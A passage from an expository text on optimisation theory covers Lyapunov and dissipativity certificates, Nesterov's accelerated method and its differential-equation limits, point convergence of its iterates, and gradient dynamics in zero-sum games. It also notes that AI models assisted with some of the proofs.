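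This number comes from how far the two maps can turn a vector. By the ball form of the sector constraint, a map whose curvatures differ by a factor c can turn a vector by up to arcsin((c − 1)/(c + 1)). This is 45 degrees at c = 5.83, so two such maps in a row, with a combined factor of 5.83² ≈ 34, can turn a vector by 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, z can move away from the minimum, as in the example. If the maps could change over time, z could keep moving away forever. The sector constraints allow such changes, so they cannot certify convergence.

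### The Bregman divergence as a Popov function

The Popov criterion, a stability test from 1961, uses the fact that the nonlinear map is fixed. Its Lyapunov functions consist of a quadratic term plus an integral of the map. For the inverse mirror map, with z* = ∇ψ(x*), the integral is

∫ (∇ψ*(s) − ∇ψ*(z*))·ds = ψ*(z) − ψ*(z*) − ∇ψ*(z*)·(z − z*)

where s runs from z* to z. The right side is the Bregman divergence of ψ*, which equals D(x*, x), the usual Lyapunov function for mirror descent. Li and colleagues thereby show that the usual function is a special case of the Popov functions, with a quadratic part that cancels out.

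With the Popov functions, the certificate works for every κ. The divergence D alone gives the rate. Its derivative along the flow, −∇f(x)·(x − x*), is at most −m‖x − x*‖². Since ψ has curvature at most 1/a, D is at most ‖x − x*‖²/(2a). Hence dD/dt ≤ −2amD, and the distance to the minimum is at most a constant times exp(−amt). Li and colleagues prove that no faster rate holds for all f and ψ with these curvature bounds. When the mirror map leaves x unchanged, a = 1 and the rate is again exp(−mt). The upper bounds L and b do not affect the rate.

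### A separate certificate for finite steps

Mirror descent itself, zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η∇f(∇ψ*(zₖ)), has the same two nonlinear maps and the same sector constraints, but the Popov criterion has no exact counterpart in discrete time. Along a smooth path, the integral of a gradient equals the change in its potential. Over a finite step from y to y′, convexity guarantees only that the gradient at y′ times y′ − y is at least the change in the potential. Li and colleagues therefore combine the sector and off-by-one constraints for both maps and solve a new matrix inequality.

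With η = 2/(Lb + ma), the computed factor per step matches (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Li and colleagues derive this formula by hand when f and ψ are quadratic, and some quadratics attain it, so no smaller factor can hold for the whole class. For general f and ψ, they checked the formula only numerically, at the condition numbers they tried. If L/m = b/a = 10, then κ = 100 and the factor is 99/101, or about 0.98. An earlier semidefinite program by Sun, Fazlyab and Shahrampour gives looser bounds. It is built on the Bregman divergence, which yields the best possible rate for the flow but can be too crude for the algorithm.

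Even the best bound for a class can be far too pessimistic for a particular problem, because it must hold for the worst pairing of f and ψ. In an example by Li and colleagues, the loss f is a quadratic with curvatures of about 1 and 100, and the potential ψ is a quadratic of roughly the same shape.

| Method and bound | Factor per step | Steps for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.980 | 116 |
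| Mirror descent, worst case for the class | 0.998 | about 1,300 |
| Mirror descent, this particular pair | 0.846 | 14 |

The class-wide bound suggests that mirror descent is much slower than gradient descent here, when it is actually much faster.

The theory also assumes that the curvature of ψ has positive lower and upper bounds. This excludes the negative entropy on the simplex, whose curvature grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. When the potential does not keep the iterates inside the allowed set, each step needs a projection. The 2023 paper treats the projection as another nonlinear map and uses a certificate that combines ten constraints. The computed rates are slightly worse than without projection.

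### A heavy ball that never settles

When a matrix inequality has no solution, the algorithm may still converge, since the constraints may simply be too loose. For the heavy-ball method, the failure pointed to a real problem. The method's update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

On quadratics, its best parameters are η = 4/(√L + √m)² and β = ((√L − √m)/(√L + √m))². With m = 1 and L = 25, these are η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, and the error shrinks by a factor of 2/3 per step, compared with 12/13 for gradient descent at its best step size. For general strongly convex functions, Lessard and colleagues could certify convergence with this tuning only up to L/m of about 6 with the sector constraint, and about 18 with the off-by-one constraint added. They therefore looked for a counterexample beyond 18 and found one at 25, in one dimension:

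| Range | Gradient of f |
|---|---|
| x < 1 | 25x |
| 1 ≤ x < 2 | x + 24 |
| x ≥ 2 | 25x − 24 |

The slope of this gradient is always 1 or 25, so f is strongly convex and smooth, with its minimum at zero. When the method starts at rest from x = 3.3, the iterates are −3.2, 2.8, 0.36, −1.72, 2.13 and 0.59, and they approach a cycle through 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12. All three points lie where the curvature is 25, so small deviations from the cycle die out as errors do on a quadratic. But every third iterate lands beyond x = 2, where the gradient is 24 less than 25x, and this regular disturbance keeps the oscillation going.

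In the rolling-ball flow that the heavy-ball method discretises, with position q and velocity v, these parameters correspond to a friction of α = 5/3 and a time step of √η = 1/3. The flow converges on this function, as a Lyapunov function shows:

W = f(q) − f* + ½‖v + ½αq‖² + ⅛α²‖q‖²

Differentiating gives dW/dt = −½α(‖v‖² + q·∇f(q)), which is negative everywhere except at rest at the minimum. The calculation works for any positive friction and does not involve L. The discrete method fails because its steps are too long where f curves sharply. Where the curvature is 25, the ball completes a full oscillation in about 1.27 units of time, so a single step covers more than a quarter of an oscillation.

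Rounding off the corners of the gradient would not remove the cycle, because the cycle stays more than 0.11 away from both corners. The cycle therefore also exists for twice continuously differentiable functions, the class for which *The Fastest Known First-Order Method* (2025) proposes an algorithm. More cautious tuning restores convergence. Lessard and colleagues certified this for η = 1/L and the best β for each L/m, but for large L/m the guaranteed rate was at best comparable to that of gradient descent. *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (2026) studies the best rate for this class. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced that paper's mathematical arguments under the direction of a human author.

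### Stored and supplied energy

Dissipativity theory, which Jan Willems developed in 1972, describes the same kind of certificate in terms of energy. A system is dissipative if there is a non-negative storage function V whose increase never exceeds the energy supplied, S:

V(ξₖ₊₁) − V(ξₖ) ≤ S(ξₖ, uₖ)

If S is never positive, V is a Lyapunov function. Passivity is the case where S is the product of input and output. It also helps to analyse learning in games, and *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (2026) applies it to optimisers with momentum.

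Hu and Lessard use supply functions that involve the loss, which also yields rates for functions that are convex but not strongly convex. For gradient descent with the minimum at zero, they choose S = −x·u + ‖u‖²/(2L), which is at most f* − f(x) by the sharpened tangent-plane inequality. With V = p‖x‖², the dissipation inequality becomes

−2ηp x·u + η²p‖u‖² ≤ −x·u + ‖u‖²/(2L)

For this to hold for all x and u, the terms in x·u must match, so p = 1/(2η). The condition then reduces to η/2 ≤ 1/(2L), or η ≤ 1/L. Summing over the steps gives the earlier 1/k bound for gradient descent, with k + 1 in place of k. For the flow, the η² term is absent and p = ½ works without any condition on the step size.

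Nesterov's method needs a different supply function because momentum can temporarily raise the loss. Hu and Lessard bound the supply by a weighted decrease in the loss, which makes V plus the loss gap a Lyapunov function. Solving the matrix inequality numerically led them directly to a formula for V that others had found by hand.

Such a certificate is tighter when its inequalities describe the gradient more precisely. *The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms, A Dissipativity Approach* (2022) compares three descriptions of the gradient for Nesterov's method: the sector constraint relative to the minimum, the same constraint between any two points, and inequalities that also involve loss values. The last gives the tightest known rate.

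*The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods* (2025) automates the search for Lyapunov functions by combining the feedback representation with the exact worst-case analysis that Drori and Teboulle began. It also handles some non-convex problems and parameters that change between iterations. *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (2026) applies these tools to a different kind of stability, namely how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. It computes Lyapunov functions for accelerated methods on quadratic losses.

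## Nesterov's accelerated gradient method

Yurii Nesterov published his accelerated gradient method in 1983. It computes one gradient per step, as gradient descent does, but after k steps its error on smooth convex functions falls like 1/k² instead of 1/k. It uses momentum, like the heavy-ball method, but unlike that method it cannot get trapped in a cycle. Nesterov's original proof gives little intuition, so researchers turned to the method's flow for an explanation. The flow shows that much of the speed comes from how much time a single step covers.

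### From two sequences to one flow

The method keeps two sequences, starting from y₀ = x₀:

xₖ = yₖ₋₁ − η∇f(yₖ₋₁), yₖ = xₖ + ((k − 1)/(k + 2))(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

Each iteration takes a gradient step from y to reach xₖ, then extrapolates from xₖ in the direction xₖ − xₖ₋₁ to get the next y. For η ≤ 1/L, Nesterov's guarantee is f(xₖ) − f* ≤ 2‖x₀ − x*‖²/(η(k + 1)²).

Su, Boyd and Candès, in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, derived the limit as η shrinks to zero. Combining the two updates and dividing by √η gives

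(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/√η = ((k − 1)/(k + 2))(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)/√η − √η∇f(yₖ)

Suppose that a smooth curve X(t) runs through the iterates, with t = k√η, and write X′ for its velocity and X″ for its acceleration. By Taylor's theorem, the quotient on the left is about X′ + ½√ηX″, and the one on the right is about X′ − ½√ηX″. The momentum coefficient is 1 − 3/(k + 2), or about 1 − 3√η/t. The velocity X′ cancels, and the terms of order √η give

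X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0

with X(0) = x₀ and X′(0) = 0. This equation describes a ball that starts at rest and rolls over the loss surface with friction 3/t, which is strong at first and then fades. The friction is infinite at time zero, where the standard existence theorems do not apply, but Su and colleagues prove that there is still exactly one solution.

### An energy that never rises

The loss can increase along this flow, because the trajectory can pass through the minimum and climb the other side, so the loss is not a Lyapunov function. For f(x) = ½x², the solution is x(t) = 2x₀J₁(t)/t, where J₁ is a Bessel function. It oscillates with slowly decaying amplitude and first crosses the minimum at t ≈ 3.83.

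Su and colleagues instead track a point ahead of the ball, M = X + (t/2)X′, and define the energy

E(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + 2‖M − x*‖²

By the product rule, M′ = (3/2)X′ + (t/2)X″, which the flow equation turns into −(t/2)∇f(X). Therefore

dE/dt = 2t(f(X) − f*) + t²∇f(X)·X′ − 2t∇f(X)·(M − x*)

Since M − x* = (X − x*) + (t/2)X′, the terms containing X′ cancel, which leaves

dE/dt = 2t(f(X) − f* − ∇f(X)·(X − x*)) ≤ 0

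by convexity. So t²(f(X) − f*) ≤ E(t) ≤ E(0) = 2‖x₀ − x*‖², and

f(X(t)) − f* ≤ 2‖x₀ − x*‖²/t²

Setting t = k√η in this bound gives Nesterov's guarantee with k in place of k + 1. Friction r/t with r > 3 also gives a 1/t² rate, but the constant increases from 2 to (r − 1)²/2.

### The same proof with finite steps

The energy argument carries over to the algorithm once the look-ahead point has a discrete counterpart. Take η = 1/L and aₖ = (k + 2)/2. The method is then equivalent to

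yₖ = (1 − 1/aₖ)xₖ + zₖ/aₖ, xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/L)∇f(yₖ), zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − (aₖ/L)∇f(yₖ)

with z₀ = x₀. The point zₖ plays the part of M, and the energy becomes

Eₖ = aₖ₋₁²(f(xₖ) − f*) + (L/2)‖zₖ − x*‖²

where the first term is zero at k = 0. Write a for aₖ and g for ∇f(yₖ). The descent inequality gives f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(yₖ) − ‖g‖²/(2L). The tangent plane at yₖ lies below the graph at both xₖ and x*. Using these two facts with weights a − 1 and 1, together with ayₖ − (a − 1)xₖ = zₖ, gives

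a(f(xₖ₊₁) − f*) − (a − 1)(f(xₖ) − f*) ≤ g·(zₖ − x*) − (a/(2L))‖g‖²

Expanding the square in the energy gives

(L/2)‖zₖ₊₁ − x*‖² = (L/2)‖zₖ − x*‖² − ag·(zₖ − x*) + (a²/(2L))‖g‖²

Multiply the inequality by a and add the two lines. Everything that contains g cancels, and

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ (a² − a)(f(xₖ) − f*) + (L/2)‖zₖ − x*‖² ≤ Eₖ

because aₖ² − aₖ ≤ aₖ₋₁². As in the proof for gradient descent, the finite step adds a squared term that the flow does not have. Here the descent from yₖ offsets it exactly, with nothing left over.

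### Ten times as much time per step

With η = 1/L, each gradient descent step advances time by 1/L, and each step of Nesterov's method advances it by √η = 1/√L. For L = 100, these times are 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives each method's upper bound on the loss gap as a multiple of ‖x₀ − x*‖².

| Steps | Gradient descent: time covered | Gradient descent: guaranteed gap | Nesterov: time covered | Nesterov: guaranteed gap |
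|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.00020 |

The bounds for the two flows are much closer at equal times. At time 10, the bound is 0.05 for gradient flow and 0.02 for Nesterov's flow. At time 1, gradient flow has the smaller bound, 0.5 against 2.

The longer step is possible because, in a direction with curvature λ, gradient flow decays at the rate λ, while the ball oscillates with frequency √λ. A stable step has to be short compared with the time scale of the fastest motion, which is of order 1/L for gradient flow and 1/√L for the ball. Su and colleagues find that a simple difference scheme for their equation is stable for time steps up to about 2/√L, compared with 2/L for gradient descent. For L = 100, the limits are 0.2 and 0.02.

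They call their scheme forward Euler, but it updates the position with the new velocity, so it is semi-implicit Euler as defined earlier. True forward Euler loses the acceleration. On a parabola with curvature λ and friction 3/t, one forward Euler step of length h multiplies areas in the plane of position and velocity by 1 − 3h/t + h²λ. Stability requires this factor to be at most 1, so h can be at most 3/(tL) when λ = L. Even if forward Euler tracked the flow at this limit, N steps would only reach time √(6N/L). The flow's bound at that time is L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(3N), which is the same 1/N rate as gradient descent.

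### Speed in continuous time is cheap

The 1/t² rate alone does not explain acceleration, because changing the clock speeds up Nesterov's flow just as it does gradient flow. Let Y(t) = X(t^(p/2)) for some p > 2. The curve is the same, but the bound becomes 2‖x₀ − x*‖²/t^p. Substituting into the flow equation gives

Y″ + ((p + 1)/t)Y′ + (p²/4)t^(p−2)∇f(Y) = 0

The growing factor in front of the gradient acts like extra curvature, so stable steps must shrink, as they do with gradient flow. Each stable step still covers at most about 2/√L of the original time. With L = 100 and p = 4, for example, the new flow reaches the original time 100 at time 10. It is then moving 20 times as fast as the original flow, so the longest stable step has fallen from 0.2 to 0.01.

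Rescaling time exponentially gives the flow an exponential convergence rate on convex functions, even without strong convexity. If the rescaled time speeds up without limit, the flow converges in finite time, as some flows related to Adam and Muon do. Neither rescaling reduces the number of gradient evaluations needed.

### The Bregman Lagrangian

In mechanics, a Lagrangian ℒ is usually kinetic energy minus potential energy, and a system moves along paths that make the total of ℒ over time stationary. Such paths satisfy the Euler–Lagrange equation, which equates the time derivative of ∂ℒ/∂v with ∂ℒ/∂x. For ℒ = t³(½‖v‖² − f(x)), the equation is

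d(t³X′)/dt = −t³∇f(X)

Dividing by t³ gives Nesterov's flow. The friction comes from the growing weight t³.

In 2016, Andre Wibisono, Ashia Wilson and Michael Jordan generalised this to the Bregman Lagrangian, which *A Lyapunov Analysis of Momentum Methods in Optimization* (2016) takes as its starting point:

ℒ(x, v, t) = exp(α + γ)(D(x + exp(−α)v, x) − exp(β)f(x))

Here D is the Bregman divergence of a potential ψ, and α, β and γ are functions of time. If γ′ = exp(α), the Euler–Lagrange equation simplifies to

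d∇ψ(X + exp(−α)X′)/dt = −exp(α + β)∇f(X)

A look-ahead point thus moves in dual coordinates, as in mirror flow, but along the gradient at X. If also β′ ≤ exp(α), the same cancellation as before shows that

D(x*, X + exp(−α)X′) + exp(β)(f(X) − f*)

never increases, so the error falls at least as fast as exp(−β). Nesterov's flow is the case ψ(x) = ½‖x‖², exp(α) = 2/t and exp(β) = t²/4.

Wibisono and Wilson show that reparameterizing time turns one Bregman Lagrangian into another, so the faster flows in the family trace the same curves as the slower ones. They also build algorithms that match the 1/t^p rates for larger p, but these need more than the gradient. For example, the accelerated form of Newton's method with a cubic penalty reaches a rate of 1/k³ by using second derivatives, which must not change too quickly.

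The framework is useful for designing methods. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Momentum Methods in Optimization* adds a second Lagrangian for strongly convex functions, and *Unifying Variational View of Accelerated Primal-Dual Methods* (2026) extends the construction to linearly constrained problems.

### What gradients alone can achieve

No choice of Lagrangian can beat a limit that Nemirovski and Yudin established for methods that see only gradients. A quadratic in n = 2k + 1 coordinates shows where the limit comes from:

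f(x) = (L/8)(x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)² + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ)² + xₙ² − 2x₁)

Suppose that a method starts at zero and moves only along gradients it has already computed. The first gradient involves only x₁. The next can involve x₂ as well, and each further gradient reaches at most one new coordinate. After k gradients, at least k + 1 coordinates are still zero. Minimising f over the remaining ones shows that the loss gap is at least L/(16(k + 1)). The squared distance from the start to the minimum is at most (2k + 2)/3, so

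f(xₖ) − f* ≥ 3L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(32(k + 1)²)

Nesterov's guarantee is about 21 times this lower bound and shrinks at the same rate. The proof of the lower bound assumes more than twice as many parameters as steps, which is common in machine learning.

### Two methods with the same limit

Nesterov's flow handles strongly convex functions poorly, because its friction fades. On f(x) = ½x² the loss falls only like 1/t³, while gradient flow converges exponentially. Su and colleagues propose restarting the clock in the friction term whenever the ball begins to slow down. Along the flow,

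df/dt = −(3/t)‖X′‖² − ½d‖X′‖²/dt

so the loss falls for as long as the speed increases. They prove that the restarted flow converges exponentially. The restarted algorithm also appeared to converge exponentially in four experiments, including some on functions that the theorem does not cover.

If μ is known, a constant momentum coefficient is simpler. Let b = (1 − √(μη))/(1 + √(μη)), and let xₖ now stand for the points where the method evaluates gradients. Nesterov's method for strongly convex functions is then the heavy-ball update with momentum coefficient b plus one extra term:

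xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + b(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) − η∇f(xₖ) − bη(∇f(xₖ) − ∇f(xₖ₋₁))

Both methods have the limit X″ + 2√μX′ + ∇f(X) = 0. Nesterov's method has an extra term, the gradient correction, which contains the change in the gradient over one step. This change is about √η∇²f(X)X′, so the correction is of order η^(3/2). The terms that form the limit are of order η, so the correction vanishes when we divide by η and let η go to zero.

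Shi, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Acceleration Phenomenon via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, keep the terms of order √η. For Nesterov's method this gives a modified flow:

X″ + 2√μX′ + √η∇²f(X)X′ + (1 + √(μη))∇f(X) = 0

The modified flow for the heavy-ball method is the same as for Nesterov's method, but without the Hessian term, which adds friction in directions of high curvature. With L = 100, μ = 1 and η = 0.01, the friction for the heavy-ball method is 2 in every direction, while for Nesterov's method it ranges from 2.1 where the curvature is 1 to 12 where it is 100. On a parabola with curvature 100, the heavy-ball method oscillates and shrinks the error by about 10% per step, while Nesterov's method removes it in a single step.

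Despite its slow oscillation, the heavy-ball method with this tuning has nearly the same long-run rate on quadratics as Nesterov's method. The guarantees differ when the curvature changes. For Nesterov's method with η = 1/(4L), Shi and colleagues prove a bound on the number of steps that grows like √(L/μ). For the heavy-ball method, their proof requires η = μ/(16L²), and the bound grows like L/μ, as for gradient descent. In the example, the two step sizes are 0.0025 and 0.00000625.

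The Lyapunov functions show that the gap arises from discretizing the flow, which adds a positive term proportional to η‖∇f‖². In Nesterov's method, the gradient correction dissipates enough energy to cancel this term. The heavy-ball method has no gradient correction, so its proof requires η to be small enough for ordinary friction to cancel the term.

The correction also led to a new bound on the gradient norm for the original method on convex functions. The method's modified flow has an energy whose derivative is at most −√η t²‖∇f(X)‖². Since the energy cannot become negative, the integral of √η t²‖∇f(X)‖² stays bounded, and the smallest squared gradient norm up to time t falls like 1/(√η t³). Shi and colleagues proved a corresponding bound for the algorithm, in which the smallest squared gradient norm in k steps falls like L²/k³, faster than the L²/k² implied by the 1/k² bound on the loss.

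### Euler's three methods on the modified flows

*Acceleration via Symplectic Discretization of High-Resolution Differential Equations* (Shi, Su and colleagues, 2019) discretises the modified flows in three ways. It replaces the Hessian term with a difference of gradients, so no scheme needs second derivatives. The last column of the table gives the paper's guarantees for L = 100 and μ = 1.

| Modified flow | Scheme | Step size η | Guaranteed factor per step for the loss gap | Steps for a tenfold reduction |
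|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | Semi-implicit | 4/(9L) | 1/(1 + √(μ/L)/9) | 208 |
| Nesterov | Forward | μ/(100L²) | 1 − μ/(80L) | 18,400 |
| Nesterov | Implicit | 1/L | 1/(1 + √(μ/L)/4) | 93 |
| Heavy-ball | Semi-implicit | μ/(16L²) | 1/(1 + μ/(16L)) | 3,700 |
| Heavy-ball | Forward | μ/(36L²) | 1 − μ/(48L) | 11,100 |
| Heavy-ball | Implicit | 1/L | 1/(1 + √(μ/L)/4) | 93 |

Implicit Euler achieves an accelerated rate on both flows, but each step takes a lot of computation. Among the schemes that take less computation per step, only semi-implicit Euler on Nesterov's modified flow has a guaranteed accelerated rate. This scheme differs from Nesterov's method only by a factor of 1/(1 − √(μη)) in two terms of the velocity update.

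The constants in the semi-implicit guarantee are loose. In the example, gradient descent with η = 1/L is guaranteed to reduce the gap tenfold in about 115 steps, fewer than the 208 in the table, and Nesterov's own rate of 1 − √(μ/L) per step implies about 22. The semi-implicit guarantee is better than that of gradient descent only when L/μ exceeds roughly 320.

Forward Euler on Nesterov's flow can also perform better than its entry suggests. The 2018 stability analysis by Shi and colleagues allows steps of order 1/L for this flow. On quadratics with curvatures between 1 and 100, forward Euler with η = 0.01 shrinks the error by at least 5% per step in the long run, which is an accelerated rate. With the same η, it diverges on the heavy-ball flow. Forward Euler on Nesterov's flow may thus accelerate more generally, but their proof does not establish this.

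For functions that are convex but not strongly convex, applying semi-implicit Euler to a slightly altered flow gives exactly Nesterov's original method, and the paper proves the 1/k² rate for η ≤ 1/(3L). It has no convergence guarantee for forward Euler in this case.

### A flow that gives Nesterov's method exactly

Muehlebach and Jordan (2019), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Nesterov Acceleration*, avoid the limit of small steps altogether. They start from a flow that evaluates the gradient ahead of the ball:

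x″ + 2dx′ + (1/L)∇f(x + bx′) = 0

with κ = L/μ, d = 1/(√κ + 1) and b = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). This b is the momentum coefficient from above at η = 1/L, and 2d + b = 1. Let q be the position and p the velocity. Semi-implicit Euler with a time step of 1 updates the velocity first:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ − 2dpₖ − (1/L)∇f(qₖ + bpₖ), qₖ₊₁ = qₖ + pₖ₊₁

Since 1 − 2d = b, setting yₖ = qₖ + bpₖ gives qₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/L)∇f(yₖ), which is exactly Nesterov's method, with pₖ₊₁ = qₖ₊₁ − qₖ as the latest move. Evaluating the gradient ahead of the current point produces the same kind of friction as the gradient correction, because the difference between ∇f(x + bx′) and ∇f(x) is b times the average Hessian between the two points, applied to x′.

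When the time step is shorter than 1, each update is reversible, like the flow, but at a step of 1, different starting points can land on the same point. Muehlebach and Jordan tested longer steps on a version of the function that makes the heavy-ball method cycle, with curvatures 1 and 5. At a step of 1.3, the method diverged from some starting points. Muehlebach and Jordan also show that the method contracts areas in the plane of position and velocity at least as fast as the flow does. This alone does not give a convergence rate, so they prove the accelerated rate with a separate Lyapunov function.

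### More accurate integrators

Runge–Kutta methods evaluate the velocity at several nearby points in each step. A method of order q has a local error proportional to h^(q+1), where h is the time step. Forward Euler is the case q = 1. In *Direct Runge-Kutta Discretization Achieves Acceleration* (2018), Zhang, Mokhtari and colleagues apply such methods to a flow like Nesterov's but with friction 5/t. They prove that the loss gap after N steps is of order N^(−2q/(q+1)), which is N^(−4/3) for q = 2 and N^(−8/5) for q = 4.

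The exponent comes from the limit on the step size h. Keeping the sum of N local errors bounded requires h to shrink like N^(−1/(q+1)), so the method reaches a time of order N^(q/(q+1)), where the flow's gap is of order one over the square of that time. The rate approaches 1/N² for large q but never reaches it. The function must have q + 2 bounded derivatives and the user has to choose N in advance, whereas Nesterov's method needs only a bound on how fast the gradient changes.

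Zhang and colleagues obtain faster rates when the loss is very flat near its minimum. For a sum of fourth powers, such as those of the entries of Ax + b, a fourth-order method on a faster flow converges at a rate of N^(−16/5). This is consistent with the lower bound, whose hard example is a quadratic and so keeps its full curvature at the minimum. On a flat function, the curvature falls as the iterates approach the minimum, which offsets the growing factor in front of the gradient and keeps longer steps stable.

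### Whether the flow settles at one minimum

The parameters may not converge even when the loss converges to f*. If f has many minimisers, the iterates might keep drifting among them. Gradient flow cannot drift this way because its distance to every minimiser never increases. Under Nesterov's flow that distance can grow, and for decades it was not known whether the flow and the algorithm converge to a single minimiser.

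For friction r/t with r > 3, earlier work proved convergence by showing that the integral of t(f(X) − f*) is finite. Su and colleagues bound this integral by (r − 1)²‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2(r − 3)), which becomes infinite at Nesterov's value r = 3. Jang and Ryu (2025) avoid the integral in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* and use only the energy from the 1/t² proof.

That energy never increases when any minimiser z replaces x*, so it has a finite limit for each z. Because the energy is bounded, the look-ahead point M is too. Since d(t²X)/dt = 2tM, X is a weighted average of past values of M, so the trajectory also stays bounded. It must therefore keep returning close to at least one point, and every such point is a minimiser because the loss converges to f*. It remains to show that there is only one such point.

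Suppose there are two, z₁ and z₂. Let hᵢ = ‖X − zᵢ‖². Since hᵢ′ = 2X′·(X − zᵢ), expanding the square in the energy for zᵢ gives

Eᵢ = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½t²‖X′‖² + thᵢ′ + 2hᵢ

The first two terms are the same for both minimisers, so subtracting the energies removes them. With h = h₁ − h₂ and H = E₁ − E₂,

th′ + 2h = H

This is a linear differential equation, even though the flow is not linear. Multiplying by t turns the left side into the derivative of t²h, so

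h(t) = (1/t²)∫₀ᵗ sH(s)ds

Because the energies converge, H has a limit H∞. The integral gives the most weight to late times, so h converges to H∞/2. But h is close to −‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever X is close to z₁, and close to +‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever X is close to z₂. Since h has a single limit, these values must be equal, so z₁ = z₂.

### The same steps for the iterates

For the algorithm, let u and w be two points to which the iterates keep returning. Set hₖ = ‖xₖ − u‖² − ‖xₖ − w‖², and let Hₖ be the difference between the discrete energies Eₖ for u and w. The loss terms cancel again. From the three-sequence form of the method,

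xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/aₖ)xₖ + zₖ₊₁/aₖ

This keeps the iterates bounded, because each is a weighted average of the previous iterate and a bounded point. The squares ‖xₖ‖² cancel in hₖ, which leaves a linear function of xₖ plus a constant, so the same relation holds for the differences:

hₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/aₖ)hₖ + (1/aₖ)(2/L)Hₖ₊₁

At each step, hₖ moves a fraction 1/aₖ of the way towards (2/L)Hₖ₊₁, which converges. The fractions shrink only like 2/k, so their sum is infinite and hₖ converges to the same limit. Comparing the values near u and w shows that u = w, as before. The sequence yₖ converges to the same minimiser.

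Jang and Ryu announced the proof for the flow on 21 October 2025 and the proof for the algorithm on 24 October. On the same day as the second announcement, Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen contacted them with a proof for the algorithm that built on the first. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) also proves weak convergence in infinite-dimensional spaces, meaning that every fixed linear measurement of the iterates converges. It also covers FISTA, the version of the method for a smooth loss plus a convex term that need not be smooth.

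Jang and Ryu extended their proof to the optimized gradient method, which halves Nesterov's worst-case bound. *A Nesterov-Accelerated Primal-Dual Splitting Algorithm for Convex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for another accelerated method that handles nonsmooth terms.

### What ChatGPT contributed

Jang and Ryu found the proof for the flow in conversation with GPT-5 Pro. They report that about 80% of the model's arguments were wrong. They filtered out the errors and pursued the promising ideas, and the model produced the final argument. When given this proof, the model adapted it to the algorithm. Neither GPT-5 nor later versions succeeded when asked to prove the discrete result directly. Jang and Ryu attribute much of the success to working with the flow first.

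Jang and Ryu also report that a single prompt suggesting a comparison of pairs of possible limits later produced a correct proof on the third attempt. However, the proof in the log they print has a gap. It assumes that a certain function is bounded below, but the function contains the negative of the integral of t(f(X) − f*), and they suspect this integral can be infinite. The proof still derives the right difference of energies, so solving the linear equation above closes the gap.

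An early version of the paper also contained an error of this kind. It claimed partial results for friction r/t with r between 1 and 3, but Jang and Ryu withdrew them after finding a mistake in an AI-generated argument that they had checked less carefully than the main proof. They list this range as completely open.

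## Two learners in a zero-sum game

The flow of two learners with opposite goals can oscillate like Nesterov's, but it may lack the friction that eventually lets Nesterov's flow settle. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In many zero-sum games, learners that follow the flow circle an equilibrium forever. Small discretisation errors then determine whether the algorithm approaches the equilibrium or moves away from it.

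### The game xy

One player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player follows the gradient of their own goal, the flow is

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x

These are the equations of a frictionless spring, so x² + y² stays constant and the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium once every 2π units of time.

If both players update simultaneously, they carry out forward Euler:

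xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηyₖ, yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηxₖ

As with the spring, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps and 145 in 1,000. On a parabola, a small enough step makes gradient descent converge, but here the iterates diverge for every positive η.

The players can also take turns, with the second player responding to the first player's new choice: yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηxₖ₊₁. This is semi-implicit Euler, which again conserves x² + y² − ηxy. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the distance from the origin stays between about 0.976 and 1.026 forever, so alternating steps neither converge nor diverge.

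Under implicit Euler, both players use the gradients at the next point. Each step divides x² + y² by 1 + η², so the path spirals inward for every positive η. In a larger game, however, each step requires solving an equation that involves both players' next strategies.

Complex numbers make the comparison easy. With z = x + iy, the flow is dz/dt = iz, and each step multiplies z by a fixed number:

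- flow: exp(iη) = 1 + iη − ½η² − …
- forward Euler: 1 + iη
- implicit Euler: 1/(1 − iη) = 1 + iη − η² − …

For small η, a method with the multiplier 1 + iη − cη² spirals inward if c > ½ and outward if c < ½. The flow has c = ½, so a method needs a larger second-order correction than the flow's to converge.

### Affordable approximations to implicit Euler

The extragradient method replaces the unknown next point with a guess. It takes a trial forward Euler step to x̂ = x − ηy and ŷ = y + ηx, evaluates both gradients there, and uses them to step from the original point:

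xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηŷ, yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηx̂

The multiplier is 1 + iη − η², which matches that of implicit Euler through the η² term. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the method converges for η < 1. Each player computes two gradients per step.

The optimistic method saves the second gradient by extrapolating from the past. If gradients change steadily, the next one is about twice the current one minus the previous one:

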